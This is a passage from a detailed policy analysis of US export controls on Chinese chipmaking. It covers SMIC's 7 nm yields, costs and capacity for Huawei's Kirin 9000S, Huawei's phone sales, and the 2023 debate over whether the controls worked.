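The estimates from CSIS and from Patel and colleagues conflict. CSIS's 50% yield implies a defect density more than four times the figure Patel and colleagues heard. Both estimates date from shortly after the phone's launch, so SMIC's progress can't explain the gap.

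CSIS does not say how large the chip behind TSMC's 76% yield was, which limits how useful the figure is for judging SMIC. If the chip was as large as the Kirin, TSMC's D0 in 2017 was about 0.26, far better than the 0.65 implied for SMIC. If it was 40 square millimetres, TSMC's D0 was about 0.69, and SMIC was doing slightly better than TSMC had at a similar stage.

### Chips that work but miss their targets

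Some chips have no fatal defect but run too slowly or use too much power. Engineers call the share of working chips that pass these tests the parametric yield. The total yield is then:

total yield = share without a fatal defect × parametric yield

With a defect density (D0) of 0.14 per square centimetre, 86% of the Kirin chips would have no fatal defect. If 58% of those also met Huawei's targets for speed and power, the total yield would be 0.86 × 0.58 ≈ 50%. CSIS's sources and Patel and colleagues' sources could then both be right, because they would be describing different kinds of loss.

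SMIC's patterning methods could plausibly cause such losses. For example, pitch walking leaves some wires too narrow, and a chip with many such wires may work but run slower than intended.

Patel and colleagues say the parametric yield matters more but is unknown. They offer an indirect reason to think it was good. When too few chips pass, a company can relax its standards, and the phones it sells then vary more in performance. They say this happened with Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Gen 1, where phones with the same chip could differ by more than 10% once fully warmed up. Posts on Chinese forums suggested that Mate 60 Pro phones varied little.

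The similarity between phones is weak evidence of a good process, as Patel and colleagues partly concede, since nobody had rigorously tested many phones under the same conditions. The phones would also be uniform if Huawei kept strict standards and threw away many working chips, or if it set the speed low enough for most chips to reach. The Kirin 9000S does run at lower clock speeds than the Kirin 9000.

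Wang's model offers some support for a mixture of losses. His range presumably runs from 46% for the phone processor to 25% for the largest AI chip. Random defects alone can't produce both numbers, because the D0 of 0.73 that gives 46% for the phone chip would give less than 1% for a chip of 6.6 square centimetres, about the size of Huawei's largest AI dies. The formula does give roughly 46% and 25% if about half of all chips fail for reasons unrelated to their size and D0 is about 0.11. This shows only that such a combination is possible, since Wang's results are not measurements and LaPedus' article does not include his assumptions.

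### What the yield would mean for a large AI chip

The cause of the losses matters much more for AI chips, because they are so large. Epoch AI, a research organisation, puts each of the two main dies in Huawei's Ascend 910C at about 665 square millimetres, more than six times the area of the phone processor. For 6.6 square centimetres, the Poisson model gives:

- with a D0 of 0.14, exp(−0.92) ≈ 40%
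- with a D0 of 0.65, exp(−4.3) ≈ 1.4%

At the same two defect densities, the phone chip's yields are 86% and 50%, less than a factor of two apart, while the AI chip's yields differ by a factor of almost 30. A foundry with a D0 of 0.65 could sell phone processors but would have to throw away nearly every large AI die.

If the phone chip's 50% yield instead came from a D0 of 0.14 and a parametric yield of 58%, and the AI chip had the same parametric yield, about 23% of the AI dies would be good (0.40 × 0.58). Journalists later reported a yield of about 20% for the Ascend 910B, though Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields* found that figure too low to believe. Tsai and Li's *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable* reported nearly 40% for the 910C. Both figures are much closer to 23% than to 1.4%. However, Huawei can switch off faulty cores and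 still sell the chip, which raises the yield above what the formula predicts.

The formula also underestimates the yield of large chips. Defects on real wafers tend to cluster, so a few chips have several defects and more of the others have none. Murphy's model, a common alternative, accounts for this by letting the defect density vary across the wafer. At a D0 of 0.14, it hardly changes the phone chip's yield and raises the AI chip's only from 40% to 43%. Fitted to a 50% yield for the phone chip, it gives about 5% for the AI chip instead of 1.4%, which is still far too low for ordinary commercial production.

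The same uncertainty affects forecasts of how many AI chips SMIC could make. CSIS wrote that with 35,000 wafers a month, SMIC could make perhaps 10 million AI chips a year even at low yields. A wafer has room for about 80 dies of 665 square millimetres, so SMIC could produce about 34 million dies a year and would need a yield of about 30% to get 10 million good ones. At a yield of 1.4%, it would get fewer than half a million.

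Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to need about two years before it could make large single-die AI chips. CSIS explains that AI chip companies usually adopt a process about two years after phone makers do, once the defect rate has fallen.

### The cost of a good chip

CSIS assumes that a wafer holds 550 Kirin chips and that Huawei pays SMIC $10,000 a wafer, about what Apple had paid TSMC for 7 nm wafers. The chip count is realistic, because a 300 mm wafer has the area of about 660 chips of 107 square millimetres, and some of that area is lost at the round edge and in the cuts between chips.

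If every chip on a wafer worked, each would cost about $18. At a yield of 86%, a wafer has 473 good chips at $21 each, and at 50% it has 275 at $36 each.

SMIC probably charged more than $10,000. Three people connected to Chinese chip designers told the Financial Times that SMIC's prices for 7 nm and 5 nm products were 40% to 50% higher than TSMC's for similar processes. The last column of the table uses the 50% figure.

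| Yield | Good chips per wafer | Cost per good chip at $10,000 a wafer | At $15,000 a wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 473 | $21 | $32 |
| 50% | 275 | $36 | $55 |
| 31% | 170 | $59 | $88 |
| 10% | 55 | $182 | $273 |

These calculations leave out packaging, testing and Huawei's design costs. They also assume that Huawei buys whole wafers and so bears the cost of the defective chips. If Huawei pays only for working chips, SMIC bears that cost instead. Neither company has published the terms.

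Together, the Financial Times' two claims mean that Huawei paid more than four times as much for each working chip as a TSMC customer would, because each wafer cost 1.4 to 1.5 times as much and produced less than a third as many working chips. That is a severe disadvantage for a company selling cheap phones, but a much smaller one for Huawei. hi-tech.ua's *Canalys*, a summary of data from the market research firm Canalys, gives an average price of about $1,000 for phones with Huawei's own chips in late 2023. A $36 processor is less than 4% of that price, and an $88 one is about 9%.

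Apple was already paying comparable amounts for its processors. Fomalhaut Techno Solutions, a Tokyo research company cited by CSIS, estimated in 2022 that Apple paid TSMC $46 for each 5 nm processor and $110 for each 4 nm one. Even if SMIC's yield was only a third of TSMC's, the Kirin 9000S would not have been unusually expensive for a premium phone, although it was slower than Apple's chips.

CSIS nevertheless thought that Huawei's phone business might need large subsidies or a protected home market if the yield stayed low. It calculated that $4.2 billion a year would buy SMIC's entire 7 nm output at 35,000 wafers a month (35,000 × 12 × $10,000). That sum is the full price of the wafers. If SMIC charged 40% to 50% more than TSMC, a subsidy covering only the difference would be $1.7 billion to $2.1 billion a year for the same number of wafers, plus the cost of making up for the lower yield.

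### SMIC's margins in early 2024

Some analysts looked in SMIC's accounts for evidence of a low yield. SMIC (2024) reported that its gross margin, the share of revenue left after manufacturing costs, was 13.7% in the first quarter of 2024, down from 20.8% a year earlier. The company expected it to fall to between 9% and 11% in the next quarter.

Light Reading's *Huawei's 5G phones and the cost to China's biggest chipmaker* (2024) quotes two analysts who suspected the 7 nm chips were hurting SMIC's results. Richard Windsor of Radio Free Mobile thought part of the fall came from growing sales of chips made with multipatterning. Earl Lum of EJL Wireless Research said a 31% rise in SMIC's cost of sales might be a sign of "a potential yield hit".

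SMIC gave a different reason, the depreciation of new equipment, and its figures don't point to a yield problem. It shipped 43% more wafers than a year earlier (counted in equivalents of the smaller 200 mm wafer), while its total costs rose by 31%, so the average cost per wafer fell by about 9%. The margin fell because average revenue per wafer dropped by more, about 17%. A large and growing number of expensive 7 nm wafers would normally push both averages up.

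Hua Hong Semiconductor, another Chinese foundry, had a much worse quarter than SMIC without making any advanced chips. Its gross margin fell from 32.1% to 6.4% in the same period, which it blamed on lower prices and idle capacity, and its *Reports 2024 First Quarter Results* (2024) lists no process finer than 55 nm. The market for ordinary chips was weak enough to explain SMIC's fall too, and SMIC's margin had recovered to 22.5% by the first quarter of 2025 (SMIC, 2025).

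None of this shows that SMIC made money on 7 nm chips. If Huawei bought whole wafers at a high price, SMIC could earn a normal margin no matter how many chips failed. Gross margin is therefore a poor guide to yield.

### How many wafers SMIC could process

Estimates of SMIC's 7 nm capacity in 2023 differ by a factor of three, even within CSIS's paper. The paper's best-known figure, enough chips for 231 million phones a year, is hypothetical. It assumes that SMIC processes 35,000 wafers a month at 7 nm, with 550 chips on each and a yield of 100% (35,000 × 12 × 550). The 35,000 was SMIC's planned capacity for its SN2 factory, with no date given, and nobody reported that SMIC had reached it.

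One of CSIS's industry sources said that SMIC could process 35,000 wafers a month with FinFETs across its two advanced Shanghai factories, and that it was using about a third of that capacity for 7 nm. That is roughly 11,700 wafers a month, enough for 77 million chips a year if every chip worked. At a yield of 50%, it would be about 38 million, well short of the 60 million phones Huawei reportedly hoped to sell in 2024.

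SMIC was still adding machines. T.P. Huang, an independent analyst cited by CSIS, estimated that by the end of 2023 SMIC would have bought enough immersion scanners to eventually support more than 50,000 FinFET wafers a month. Industry sources thought it would reach a combined 50,000 wafers a month at 14 nm and 7 nm by the end of 2024.

Patel and colleagues worked out the capacity of a single factory from its scanners. They had heard that SMIC would have 15 immersion scanners in its first 7 nm factory by mid-2024. ASML gives a top speed of 330 wafer exposures an hour for the newest model in the series, and they halved this to 165, because SMIC probably had older models and might need to expose each wafer for longer. They also assumed that each wafer needs 60 exposures. For a month of 30 days, this gives:

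15 × 165 × 24 × 30 / 60 ≈ 29,700 wafers a month

This matches the estimate of 30,000, but only if all 15 scanners run without stopping. Scanners need maintenance and adjustment, and factories have to reprint some layers when the alignment is poor. If the scanners were idle a fifth of the time, the result would be about 23,800.

However, Patel and colleagues deliberately chose a high number of exposures. Only about 40 of the 60 layers need the best scanners, and SMIC could print the rest on older machines. With 40 exposures a wafer and a fifth of the time lost, the 15 scanners could handle about 35,600 wafers a month. Their estimate of 30,000 was therefore reasonable for the lithography, assuming SMIC had the rumoured number of scanners and enough etching and deposition equipment to keep up.

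The figure of 30,000 wafers a month was an estimate of future capacity, however. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to finish installing the equipment by the end of June 2024 and to need several more quarters to reach full production. Even if they were right, SMIC could not process that many wafers when Raimondo testified.

Later estimates of SMIC's capacity disagreed. Sankar put its 7 nm capacity at about 20,000 wafers a month in 2025, with Huawei taking about 15,000. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* gave 45,000 a month for the end of that year and called this conservative. That figure included processes finer than 7 nm, but these were probably too small a part of SMIC's output to account for the whole difference.

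### How many phones Huawei sold

Phone sales are better evidence of scale than any of these estimates, since every Mate 60 Pro contained a working chip. Early sales were modest, at 1.6 million Mate 60 phones in the first six weeks, according to the market research firm Counterpoint Research. Gizmochina reported that the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo expected Huawei to ship 5.5 to 6 million of the Pro model in the second half of 2023.

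Huawei shipped 7 million phones with its own HiSilicon chips in the fourth quarter of 2023, according to Canalys figures reported by hi-tech.ua. It shipped 8 million in the first quarter of 2024, according to Sohail's *Huawei HiSilicon shipped 8 million smartphone chipsets in Q1 2024*. These phones included the cheaper nova 12 as well as the Mate 60 series.

Users of the Chinese social network Weibo gave conflicting numbers for the Mate 60 series alone. One claimed 30 million phones within four months, according to Wccftech's *Huawei Reached New Milestone With Its Mate 60 Series Launch*. This is almost certainly wrong, because it is twice Canalys' total for all HiSilicon phones over six months. Another user expected the series to pass 10 million by the end of June 2024, according to Sohail's *Huawei Reaches Another Milestone With Its Mate 60*. This post is also a weak source, but its number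 is compatible with Canalys' data.

The Canalys counts also allow a test of the yield estimates. The table shows how many wafers SMIC would have had to process each month to supply 8 million good chips in a quarter.

| Yield | Wafers a month for 8 million chips a quarter |
|---|---|
| 86% | 5,600 |
| 50% | 9,700 |
| 40% | 12,100 |
| 31% | 15,600 |
| 10% | 48,500 |

A yield of 10% is not credible, because it would have required more wafers than SMIC's entire FinFET capacity of 35,000 a month, some of which was being used to make 14 nm chips for other customers. Stockpiling before the launch could not have made up the difference. At that yield, the 15 million chips in phones sold over the two quarters would have taken about 273,000 wafers, or almost two years of production at 11,700 a month.

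SMIC's accounts are also evidence that the yield was well above 10%. Its revenue from all smartphone wafers was about $508 million in the first quarter of 2024. At $10,000 each, 48,500 wafers a month would have cost Huawei $1.45 billion a quarter, nearly three times as much. A yield near 10% would fit these figures only if Huawei paid far less than the market price or SMIC recorded the sales in another category.

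Sales don't show whether the yield was 40%, 50% or 86%, because at each of these yields SMIC would have needed about as many wafers as its 7 nm lines could process, or fewer. At 31%, it would have needed somewhat more wafers than the capacity CSIS's source reported, but that capacity estimate is too rough to rule out a 31% yield.

Huawei also used some of the wafers for AI chips. Potkin and Zhu reported in February 2024 that it was giving AI chips priority and had slowed production of the Mate 60. Each wafer has room for 550 phone chips but only about 80 large AI dies, and a larger share of the AI dies fail. At a D0 of 0.14, Huawei gives up about 15 good phone chips for every good AI die. Even a small increase in AI production could therefore delay phones for many buyers.

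The Mate 60 was consistently out of stock, and customers complained online of month-long delays. Canalys said the shortage eased during the first quarter of 2024, and TechInsights' *Q1 2024* also reported fewer supply problems. TechInsights counted 11.8 million Huawei phones worldwide in that quarter. About two thirds of them had HiSilicon chips. The share had been similar in the previous quarter, when Huawei shipped 10.4 million phones in China (Shen, *China's smartphone market slips 1% in 4Q23; Huawei back to top four*).

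Huawei fell short of its most ambitious plans. CSIS inferred from Huawei's revised projections that it expected to sell about 40 million phones in 2023, roughly half of them with the new chip. Figures from Canalys and Counterpoint suggest that it sold fewer than 9 million with the chip by the end of that year. For 2024 it was aiming for 60 to 70 million phones, according to TechNode's *Huawei aims for 70 million smartphone shipments in 2024* (2023). Tech Edition, citing Canalys data, reported that Huawei shipped 46 million in China that year, up 37% on 2023. That figure excludes sales abroad, but most of Huawei's phones went to Chinese buyers.

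Raimondo's statement was defensible when she made it, because the phone had been on sale for only three weeks and a stock of chips built up over several months could have supplied the first million or two phones. Six months later the statement no longer held, because SMIC was making enough 7 nm chips for 7 to 8 million phones a quarter. That was about a tenth of the 74 million phones that all brands shipped in China in the last quarter of 2023. SMIC's output was still far below that of TSMC, which had made a billion 7 nm chips in just over two years.

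Estevez's "low-yield" claim was safer, since most of the estimates put SMIC's yield well below TSMC's. He also predicted that the process would degrade, but by Sankar's estimate the yield rose by at least 20 percentage points between late 2023 and 2025, while SMIC was running many of the machines that Estevez expected to deteriorate. Sankar still thought that SMIC's yields could limit how many phones Huawei shipped in 2025.

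## Autumn 2023: the dispute over what the chip proved

Raimondo and Estevez judged the Kirin 9000S by how many chips SMIC could make and how many of them worked. Critics of the October 2022 controls mostly asked why SMIC could make the chip at all. People used four standards of success that autumn, and the controls did better on some than on others.

| Standard | Position in autumn 2023 |
|---|---|
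| Stop SMIC from making 7 nm chips | Not met |
| Push SMIC back to chips older than 14 nm | Not met, since SMIC still made both 14 nm and 7 nm chips |
| Keep the volume of advanced chips small | Too early to tell |
| Keep SMIC as far behind TSMC as possible | Unclear, since SMIC was years behind but had been before the rule too |

### The standard in the 2022 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) wrote in the rule that it intended to "limit" China's ability to make advanced chips, a word that almost any result would fit. The licensing provisions are more exact, because the presumption of denial applied to every Chinese-owned factory past the 16/14 nm threshold, even if its output was small or its yield low. The law firm Thompson Hine (2022) quotes the announcement, which said the aim was to restrict China's ability to "both purchase and manufacture certain high-end chips".

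Estevez described the aim in similar terms three weeks later at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He said the limits on tools were there "to preclude the highest end chips from being made" (transcript, CNAS, *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez*, 2022). By that standard, SMIC had already made chips the rule was meant to prevent before the rule existed, so the rule could succeed only by forcing SMIC back to less advanced ones.

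The aim of a wide lead comes from a September 2022 speech by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan. He said the United States would stop trying to stay a fixed distance ahead and would "maintain as large of a lead as possible", as Matthew Schleich and William Reinsch of CSIS recount. Raimondo's test of production "at scale" doesn't appear in the rule's thresholds for factories.

Volume still matters for one of the rule's purposes, slowing China's development of AI. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 24,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, according to Patel and colleagues, so a country that could make only a few thousand comparable chips a year would be at a serious disadvantage. However, a small output might be enough for some weapons.

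### The argument that the thresholds left 7 nm tools on sale

Patel and colleagues wrote on 12 September 2023 that the controls were failing because BIS had set the limits in the wrong place. In their view, SMIC could use effectively all the equipment that TSMC and Intel had used for their own 7 nm-class processes, including ASML's NXT:1980-series immersion scanners.

They did not expect the lack of EUV machines to stop SMIC at 7 nm either. They estimated that multipatterning could produce a 5 nm-class process with more than 130 million transistors per square millimetre. Lithography would cost 55% to 60% more than with EUV, but it makes up only about 30% of the cost of processing a 5 nm wafer. The total cost would therefore rise by:

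0.30 × 55% to 60% ≈ 17% to 18%

They rounded this to 20%. A lower yield would raise the cost of each working chip, but they thought Chinese subsidies could cover the difference.

The article lists 20 further controls that Western governments could impose, including bans on immersion scanners, on servicing machines already in China, and on supplies such as resist, masks and gases. Patel and colleagues did not endorse any particular item but wrote that half measures would not work.

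The phone itself is weak evidence for their argument, since SMIC already had most of its 7 nm equipment when BIS set the thresholds. The thresholds had more effect on how many machines SMIC could add afterwards, and the argument is much stronger on that point.

CSIS cites two columnists who thought the controls were useful even with these gaps. Tim Culpan of Bloomberg called them "porous, not useless". Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, argued that pursuing 7 nm might even slow China down, because Chinese engineers who spent years on it with foreign machines were not learning to make older chips with Chinese ones. He thought they would need that experience to get past 5 nm.

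Thompson's argument depends on China having to choose between the two. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, reports in *A New Era for the Chinese Semiconductor Industry* (American Affairs, spring 2024) that SMIC was doing both. It was setting up 40 nm and 28 nm lines that used foreign scanners but no American equipment, while its advanced factories made Huawei's chips.

### The argument that the controls came too late

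Gregory Allen, who wrote the longer CSIS paper on the phone, thought the chip showed that the controls had been poorly timed and executed. He distinguished evidence that the controls had not achieved everything from evidence that they were useless. Since 2018 the US government had repeatedly imposed controls that were threatening enough to make Chinese companies stockpile but too weak to stop them. In his view, the country had accepted nearly all the drawbacks of an aggressive policy without getting all the benefits. Allied controls, which he considered essential, had only just begun.

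Allen saw a dilemma behind the delays. Controls are most effective early, when allies may think them unjustified, but by the time the evidence is clear, Chinese companies have already bought what they need. He therefore wanted better intelligence, and was alarmed that the phone had surprised senior officials even though Chinese executives had been publicly discussing reports of it in July. He also criticised Congress for preparing to cut BIS's budget in real terms.

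Fuller put more of the blame on loose licensing, although SMIC already had most of the machines behind the first phones.

The delay was not simply a mistake. By Triolo's account, US, Japanese and Dutch officials had been discussing controls for nearly two years, and the Japanese and Dutch preferred a limit at 10 nm or below. The talks broke down when the US government chose 16/14 nm. The Defense Department had apparently pressed for a tougher line after reports in summer 2022 that SMIC was making 7 nm chips. Estevez described the allies as more willing. He told the CNAS audience that they had wanted the United States to show it would bear some of the cost, and he called the rule a "down payment".

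If Triolo is right, the US government had to choose between imposing a strict limit alone and a looser one with allies. A joint limit at 10 nm would have formally covered SMIC's 7 nm line. But SMIC could have kept buying machines for its 14 nm factory and used them to make 7 nm chips, so an earlier agreement with allies might not have helped much.

Blaming enforcement also makes the policy hard to test, because its supporters can explain any failure by saying that officials were not strict enough. Fuller avoided this problem by predicting that strict enforcement would eventually push SMIC back to 14 nm.

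### The argument that the controls were working

Schleich and Reinsch concluded in September 2023 that the controls were limiting what China could make. TSMC had fully scaled up 7 nm production by 2019, which put SMIC four to five years behind. TSMC and Samsung were already making 3 nm chips with EUV, and Apple announced an iPhone with a 3 nm chip that same month. Multipatterning raised SMIC's costs, and they thought its yield could be as low as 15%. They would expect a company without EUV to have a slow and expensive 7 nm process.

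Raimondo made the same argument on the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in April 2024. She said the chip showed that the controls were working, because it was "not nearly as good" and "years behind what we have in the United States", according to Quartz. In its report on the interview, Fortune (2024) pointed out that 7 nm was generations ahead of where the US government had hoped to stop China.

But the Dutch government had refused to license EUV machines well before the October 2022 rule. SMIC's higher costs are evidence that this earlier decision worked, and they reveal little about the controls Raimondo was defending.

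The gap with TSMC had not clearly widened either. When SMIC first offered 14 nm chips in 2019, TSMC was already selling 7 nm ones. In September 2023, SMIC was at 7 nm and TSMC was at 3 nm. SMIC was two nodes behind both times, if 10 nm and 5 nm count as nodes. SMIC might have caught up if it had had EUV machines, so the Dutch refusal to allow their export probably helped keep the gap open.

Raimondo's comparison with the United States also depends on which chips count as American. In an interview in *Huawei, SMIC, and Future of Export Controls* (Zhang and Schneider, 2023), Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis pointed out that the best Intel process on sale that September was Intel 7, which he considered on par with SMIC's. TSMC made Apple's more advanced chips in Taiwan. Patel's comparison was out of date once Intel sold chips from its next process, which it planned to do later that year.

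### The argument that the controls backfired

Triolo thought the most important effect of the controls was on Chinese companies' incentives. Before the controls, he writes, Chinese chipmakers bought the best equipment available and largely ignored the government's targets for domestic production. The controls gave them a reason to design out American technology. SMIC and China's memory-chip makers and toolmakers began to work together much more closely, with Huawei as the main private investor and organiser.

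One industry insider told Triolo that SMIC's FinFET development probably "would have gone nowhere if Huawei had not lost access to TSMC". Huawei was a large customer that would accept SMIC's expensive process because it had no alternative. However, Huawei lost access to TSMC because of the May 2020 rule, so this is evidence against that rule, not the 2022 factory controls.

Chinese state media made a broader claim. Within days of the launch, a Global Times editorial declared that "extreme suppression has failed", according to a Bloomberg story carried by TechCentral. A later Global Times commentary, *Why US containment policy ineffective in holding back Chinese manufacturers?* (2023), warned that a further crackdown would backfire. It cited the foreign ministry's position that sanctions only strengthened China's resolve and capacity for self-reliance. China Daily's *US cannot deprive China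 of right to development* (2023) conceded that the processor was a generation behind the 5 nm chips common in American products, but said it served as a warning to Washington.

SMIC made the Kirin 9000S largely with foreign equipment, so the chip does not show that Chinese tools had replaced foreign ones. Global Voices (2023) reported that technology commentators who examined the chip soon concluded that SMIC had used old technology. Fuller's figures, from an unnamed investment bank, show how far Chinese toolmakers were from replacing foreign suppliers. The table gives the Chinese toolmakers' combined share of the tools that three Chinese chipmakers bought.

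| Chipmaker | Period | Chinese share of etching equipment | Chinese share of deposition equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| YMTC, advanced flash memory | 2021 | 21% | 10% |
| Hua Hong, mostly older logic chips | January to October 2022 | 38% | 14% |
| GTA, older power and analogue chips | January to October 2022 | 87% | 53% |

More advanced factories bought less Chinese equipment. Nearly all of these purchases predate the October 2022 rule, so they cannot show how Chinese toolmakers responded to it. Later sales figures suggest a response. The ten largest Chinese toolmakers increased their combined revenue by 39%, to $2.2 billion, in the first half of 2023, according to the Chinese consultancy CINNO Research, cited by CSIS. Naura, one of the largest, forecast growth of 42% to 57% for the full year.

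Fuller was sceptical of stronger claims. Reuters had reported that Chinese toolmakers won almost half of all orders in the first eight months of 2023. He found that the underlying report counted machines regardless of price and left out most of the advanced factories. He also thought that Chinese toolmakers might fall further behind if they could not work with leading chipmakers. The American company KLA, for example, improves its measuring machines with data from the world's most advanced factories.

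Chinese companies had also begun replacing American suppliers before 2022. By May 2021, more than 800 people at YMTC had been working on this full-time for two years. That start date still fits Triolo's argument if the argument includes the earlier controls on ZTE and Huawei, since Allen agrees that self-sufficiency in chips became a national security priority for China after 2018. The controls clearly strengthened the incentive to replace foreign tools, but in 2023 Chinese companies could not yet do so at 7 nm.

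### Why a limit set at a node is hard to apply

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had good reasons to set its limit at a technology node. It explained that chips with smaller features are faster, store more data and use energy more efficiently, which makes them more useful to an army. A node limit also lets factories keep making ordinary chips. Estevez wanted Chinese factories to continue producing chips for washing machines and car airbags, and said General Motors should not have to park unfinished cars while it waited for a chip.

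A rule based on a node is hard for exporters to apply because the node describes the finished chip, not the machine they sell. In the interview with Zhang and Schneider, the analyst Doug O'Laughlin gave the example of a tool that deposits metal. If it works for widely spaced wires, it will usually work for finer ones too, because lithography sets the spacing. The exporter therefore can't tell from the tool's specification which chips a factory will make with it, and has to find out what the factory is doing.

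BIS had faced a similar problem before. Its older rules restricted Americans' work abroad only if those Americans knew they were helping a weapons programme. In 2022 it wrote that China's mixing of civilian and military industry made this hard to tell, so it would require licences for work on advanced chips even if nobody could determine their final use. Exporters instead had to know whether a machine was for a 7 nm line.

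Patel thought that many sellers could know. Toolmakers' engineers visit factories regularly to maintain and adjust machines, and Applied Materials attaches a service contract to most of those it sells. If a customer asks for help with copper wires at 36 nm, he said, the engineer should realise that no 14 nm process has wires that fine. (His figure is slightly too low for TSMC's 7 nm process, but the wires in its 16 nm process are much farther apart, so his point holds.)

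O'Laughlin was less sure, because a toolmaker's Chinese staff might do this work without telling headquarters much. Under the October 2022 rule, American engineers could no longer service SMIC's advanced lines, so their employers lost one of the best ways to learn what was happening there.

BIS could avoid asking how a machine would be used by controlling every machine capable of working at 7 nm. But most of those machines also make 28 nm chips, so this would restrict the ordinary production BIS wanted to spare. It could instead control only machines designed for advanced nodes. Fuller criticised BIS for moving towards that wording in October 2023, because a machine designed for an older node may still work at a newer one. EUV scanners are the main exception to this overlap, because chipmakers have little reason to use them for older chips. A ban on the machine is therefore nearly equivalent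 to a ban on the node.

### Controls on tools, companies and countries

The US government could also control exports by type of machine, by customer or by country. Each of these is easier for exporters to follow than a rule based on a factory's node, but each has its own gaps and drawbacks.

| What the control covers | What the exporter must know | Main gap | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A type of machine | Its specification | Similar machines just outside the limit | Lost sales to every Chinese factory, including those making older chips |
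| A named company or factory | The real buyer | Shell companies and resellers | Lost sales to that customer, which foreign competitors may pick up |
| All chip factories in a country | The destination | Suppliers in countries without the same rule | Loss of the whole market, and possible retaliation |

A ban on a type of machine costs the seller least when nobody else makes it, because no competitor can take the business. Nobody else made the eleven kinds of American equipment that Estevez had cited, but he told the CNAS audience that ASML or Tokyo Electron, a Japanese toolmaker, could develop alternatives over time. A ban on immersion scanners would cost an ally more. ASML was preparing to ship more than 400 a year, and Patel and colleagues estimated that it had set aside over half of that capacity for Chinese demand.

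Bans on named companies let suppliers keep selling to other customers, though they can still hurt a supplier. Lam Research had sold YMTC 46% of its etching equipment in 2021. Foreign companies can also take the lost business. One source told CSIS that Japanese firms had been "gorging themselves on Chinese revenue" since American companies had to pull back. Allen doubted that BIS could find shell companies as quickly as Huawei and SMIC could create them, and he was not confident that even a complete US ban on supplying SMIC would close its two advanced factories.

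He saw a clear way to close them only through controls on all of China. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands would have to impose these controls at the same time and without warning, on many kinds of goods and especially on raw materials. Patel also argued for broad controls, using a jigsaw puzzle as a comparison. He said China could replace one missing piece, but replacing 100 out of 200 would take an unmanageable amount of work and money.

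Such a ban would be very costly for sellers. Chinese factories for older chips were supporting much of the equipment industry in 2023, when TSMC cut its planned spending by $4 billion and Intel and Samsung also cut back. Patel said that Applied Materials' year was rescued by a unit that sells tools for older kinds of chips. Triolo added that the Dutch and Japanese governments worried about Chinese retaliation. China had already begun to require export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use. Allen expected allies to be especially hard to persuade if SMIC turned out to have bought its equipment legally.

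Suppliers can get around even a broad ban. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, and according to a World Bank analysis cited by CSIS, Japanese suppliers responded by moving some production to subsidiaries and joint ventures there, which Japanese law allowed. A wider ban would also give Chinese companies more reason to develop their own tools, the effect Triolo warned about.

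### What people predicted

Fuller set out three scenarios at the end of November 2023, by which time the US government had tightened its controls on scanners.

- **Strict controls:** SMIC cannot replace its scanners or maintain its existing equipment properly, and eventually falls back from 7 nm to 14 nm. To recover, China needs its own immersion scanners and substitutes for the American parts that SMIC obtains through intermediaries.
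- **Some licensing:** SMIC keeps its 7 nm production going and may expand it somewhat. A 5 nm process is possible, though experts disagree about whether SMIC's equipment is good enough.
- **Loose licensing:** SMIC expands advanced production on a much larger scale.

He thought strict controls or some licensing were much more likely than loose licensing, because Raimondo had promised to tighten the controls and neither party in Congress would welcome a large expansion at SMIC.

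Other forecasts were more specific:

| Source | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, September 2023 | If the restrictions do not change, Huawei and SMIC have a "true 5nm" chip in 2025 or 2026, with large AI chips not long after. Chinese companies make AI chips comparable to Nvidia's A100 at SMIC, in significant volumes, within two years. |
| Schleich and Reinsch, September 2023 | 7 nm production without EUV is likely to be unprofitable and unsustainable in the long term. SMIC cannot go below 7 nm. |
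| Allen, autumn 2023 | SMIC has no clear path beyond 5 nm, and 5 nm chips made without EUV are likely to be uneconomic. |
| Triolo, spring 2024 | If SMIC gets to a 5 nm process, Huawei probably has a full range of largely Chinese-made chips by 2025. Chinese factories begin high-volume production with some form of EUV between 2027 and 2030. |

Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, was more pessimistic than Triolo about China's chipmaking. He said in January 2024 that the export controls had left China ten years behind and that the gap could last.

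The sharpest disagreement was over 5 nm. Schleich and Reinsch treated EUV as essential, while Patel and colleagues treated its absence as adding about a fifth to the cost. Patel and colleagues had the stronger case on the physics, since quadruple patterning can print wires at half the pitch of SMIC's finest ones. But the physics could not show whether SMIC would get enough working chips from each wafer to make the process worth running.

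## Policy responses from September 2023 to 2026

The US government tightened its controls on Chinese chip factories in October 2023 and again in December 2024. In between, it stopped shipments to SMIC's most advanced plant and withdrew some licences to supply Huawei, and the Dutch government began to license exports of older immersion scanners itself. These steps closed several gaps that had helped SMIC, but the company had already bought the machines that made the Kirin 9000S. The US rules have changed little since December 2024. In December 2026 Congress was considering a bill, the MATCH Act, that would rely much less on a factory's technology node.

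### What Congress asked for

On 14 September 2023, about two weeks after the phone went on sale, ten Republican members of the House of Representatives wrote to Alan Estevez, the head of BIS. They included the chairs of the committees on foreign affairs, energy and commerce, armed services, and China. In the letter, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2023) published, they asked the Commerce Department to:

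1. impose full blocking sanctions on SMIC and Huawei, which would cut them off from the US financial system
2. bar imports of SMIC's chips, especially those that threatened national security
3. apply a foreign direct product rule to both companies and all their subsidiaries
4. refuse all licences to supply Huawei and companies it had spun off, such as Honor
5. refuse all licences to supply SMIC, whatever the node
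6. revoke both companies' existing licences
7. pursue criminal charges against their executives

The third and fifth requests dealt most directly with how SMIC had obtained its machines. A foreign direct product rule for SMIC could have covered machines that American companies built in Singapore and Malaysia. If BIS refused licences for all of SMIC's factories, SMIC could no longer order a machine for an old factory and move it to an advanced one.

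The members also wrote that BIS had granted licences worth "hundreds of billions of dollars" to Chinese companies such as SMIC. The committee's own figures from 2021, which covered less than six months, came to $103 billion for SMIC and Huawei together.

### Whether SMIC broke the law by supplying Huawei

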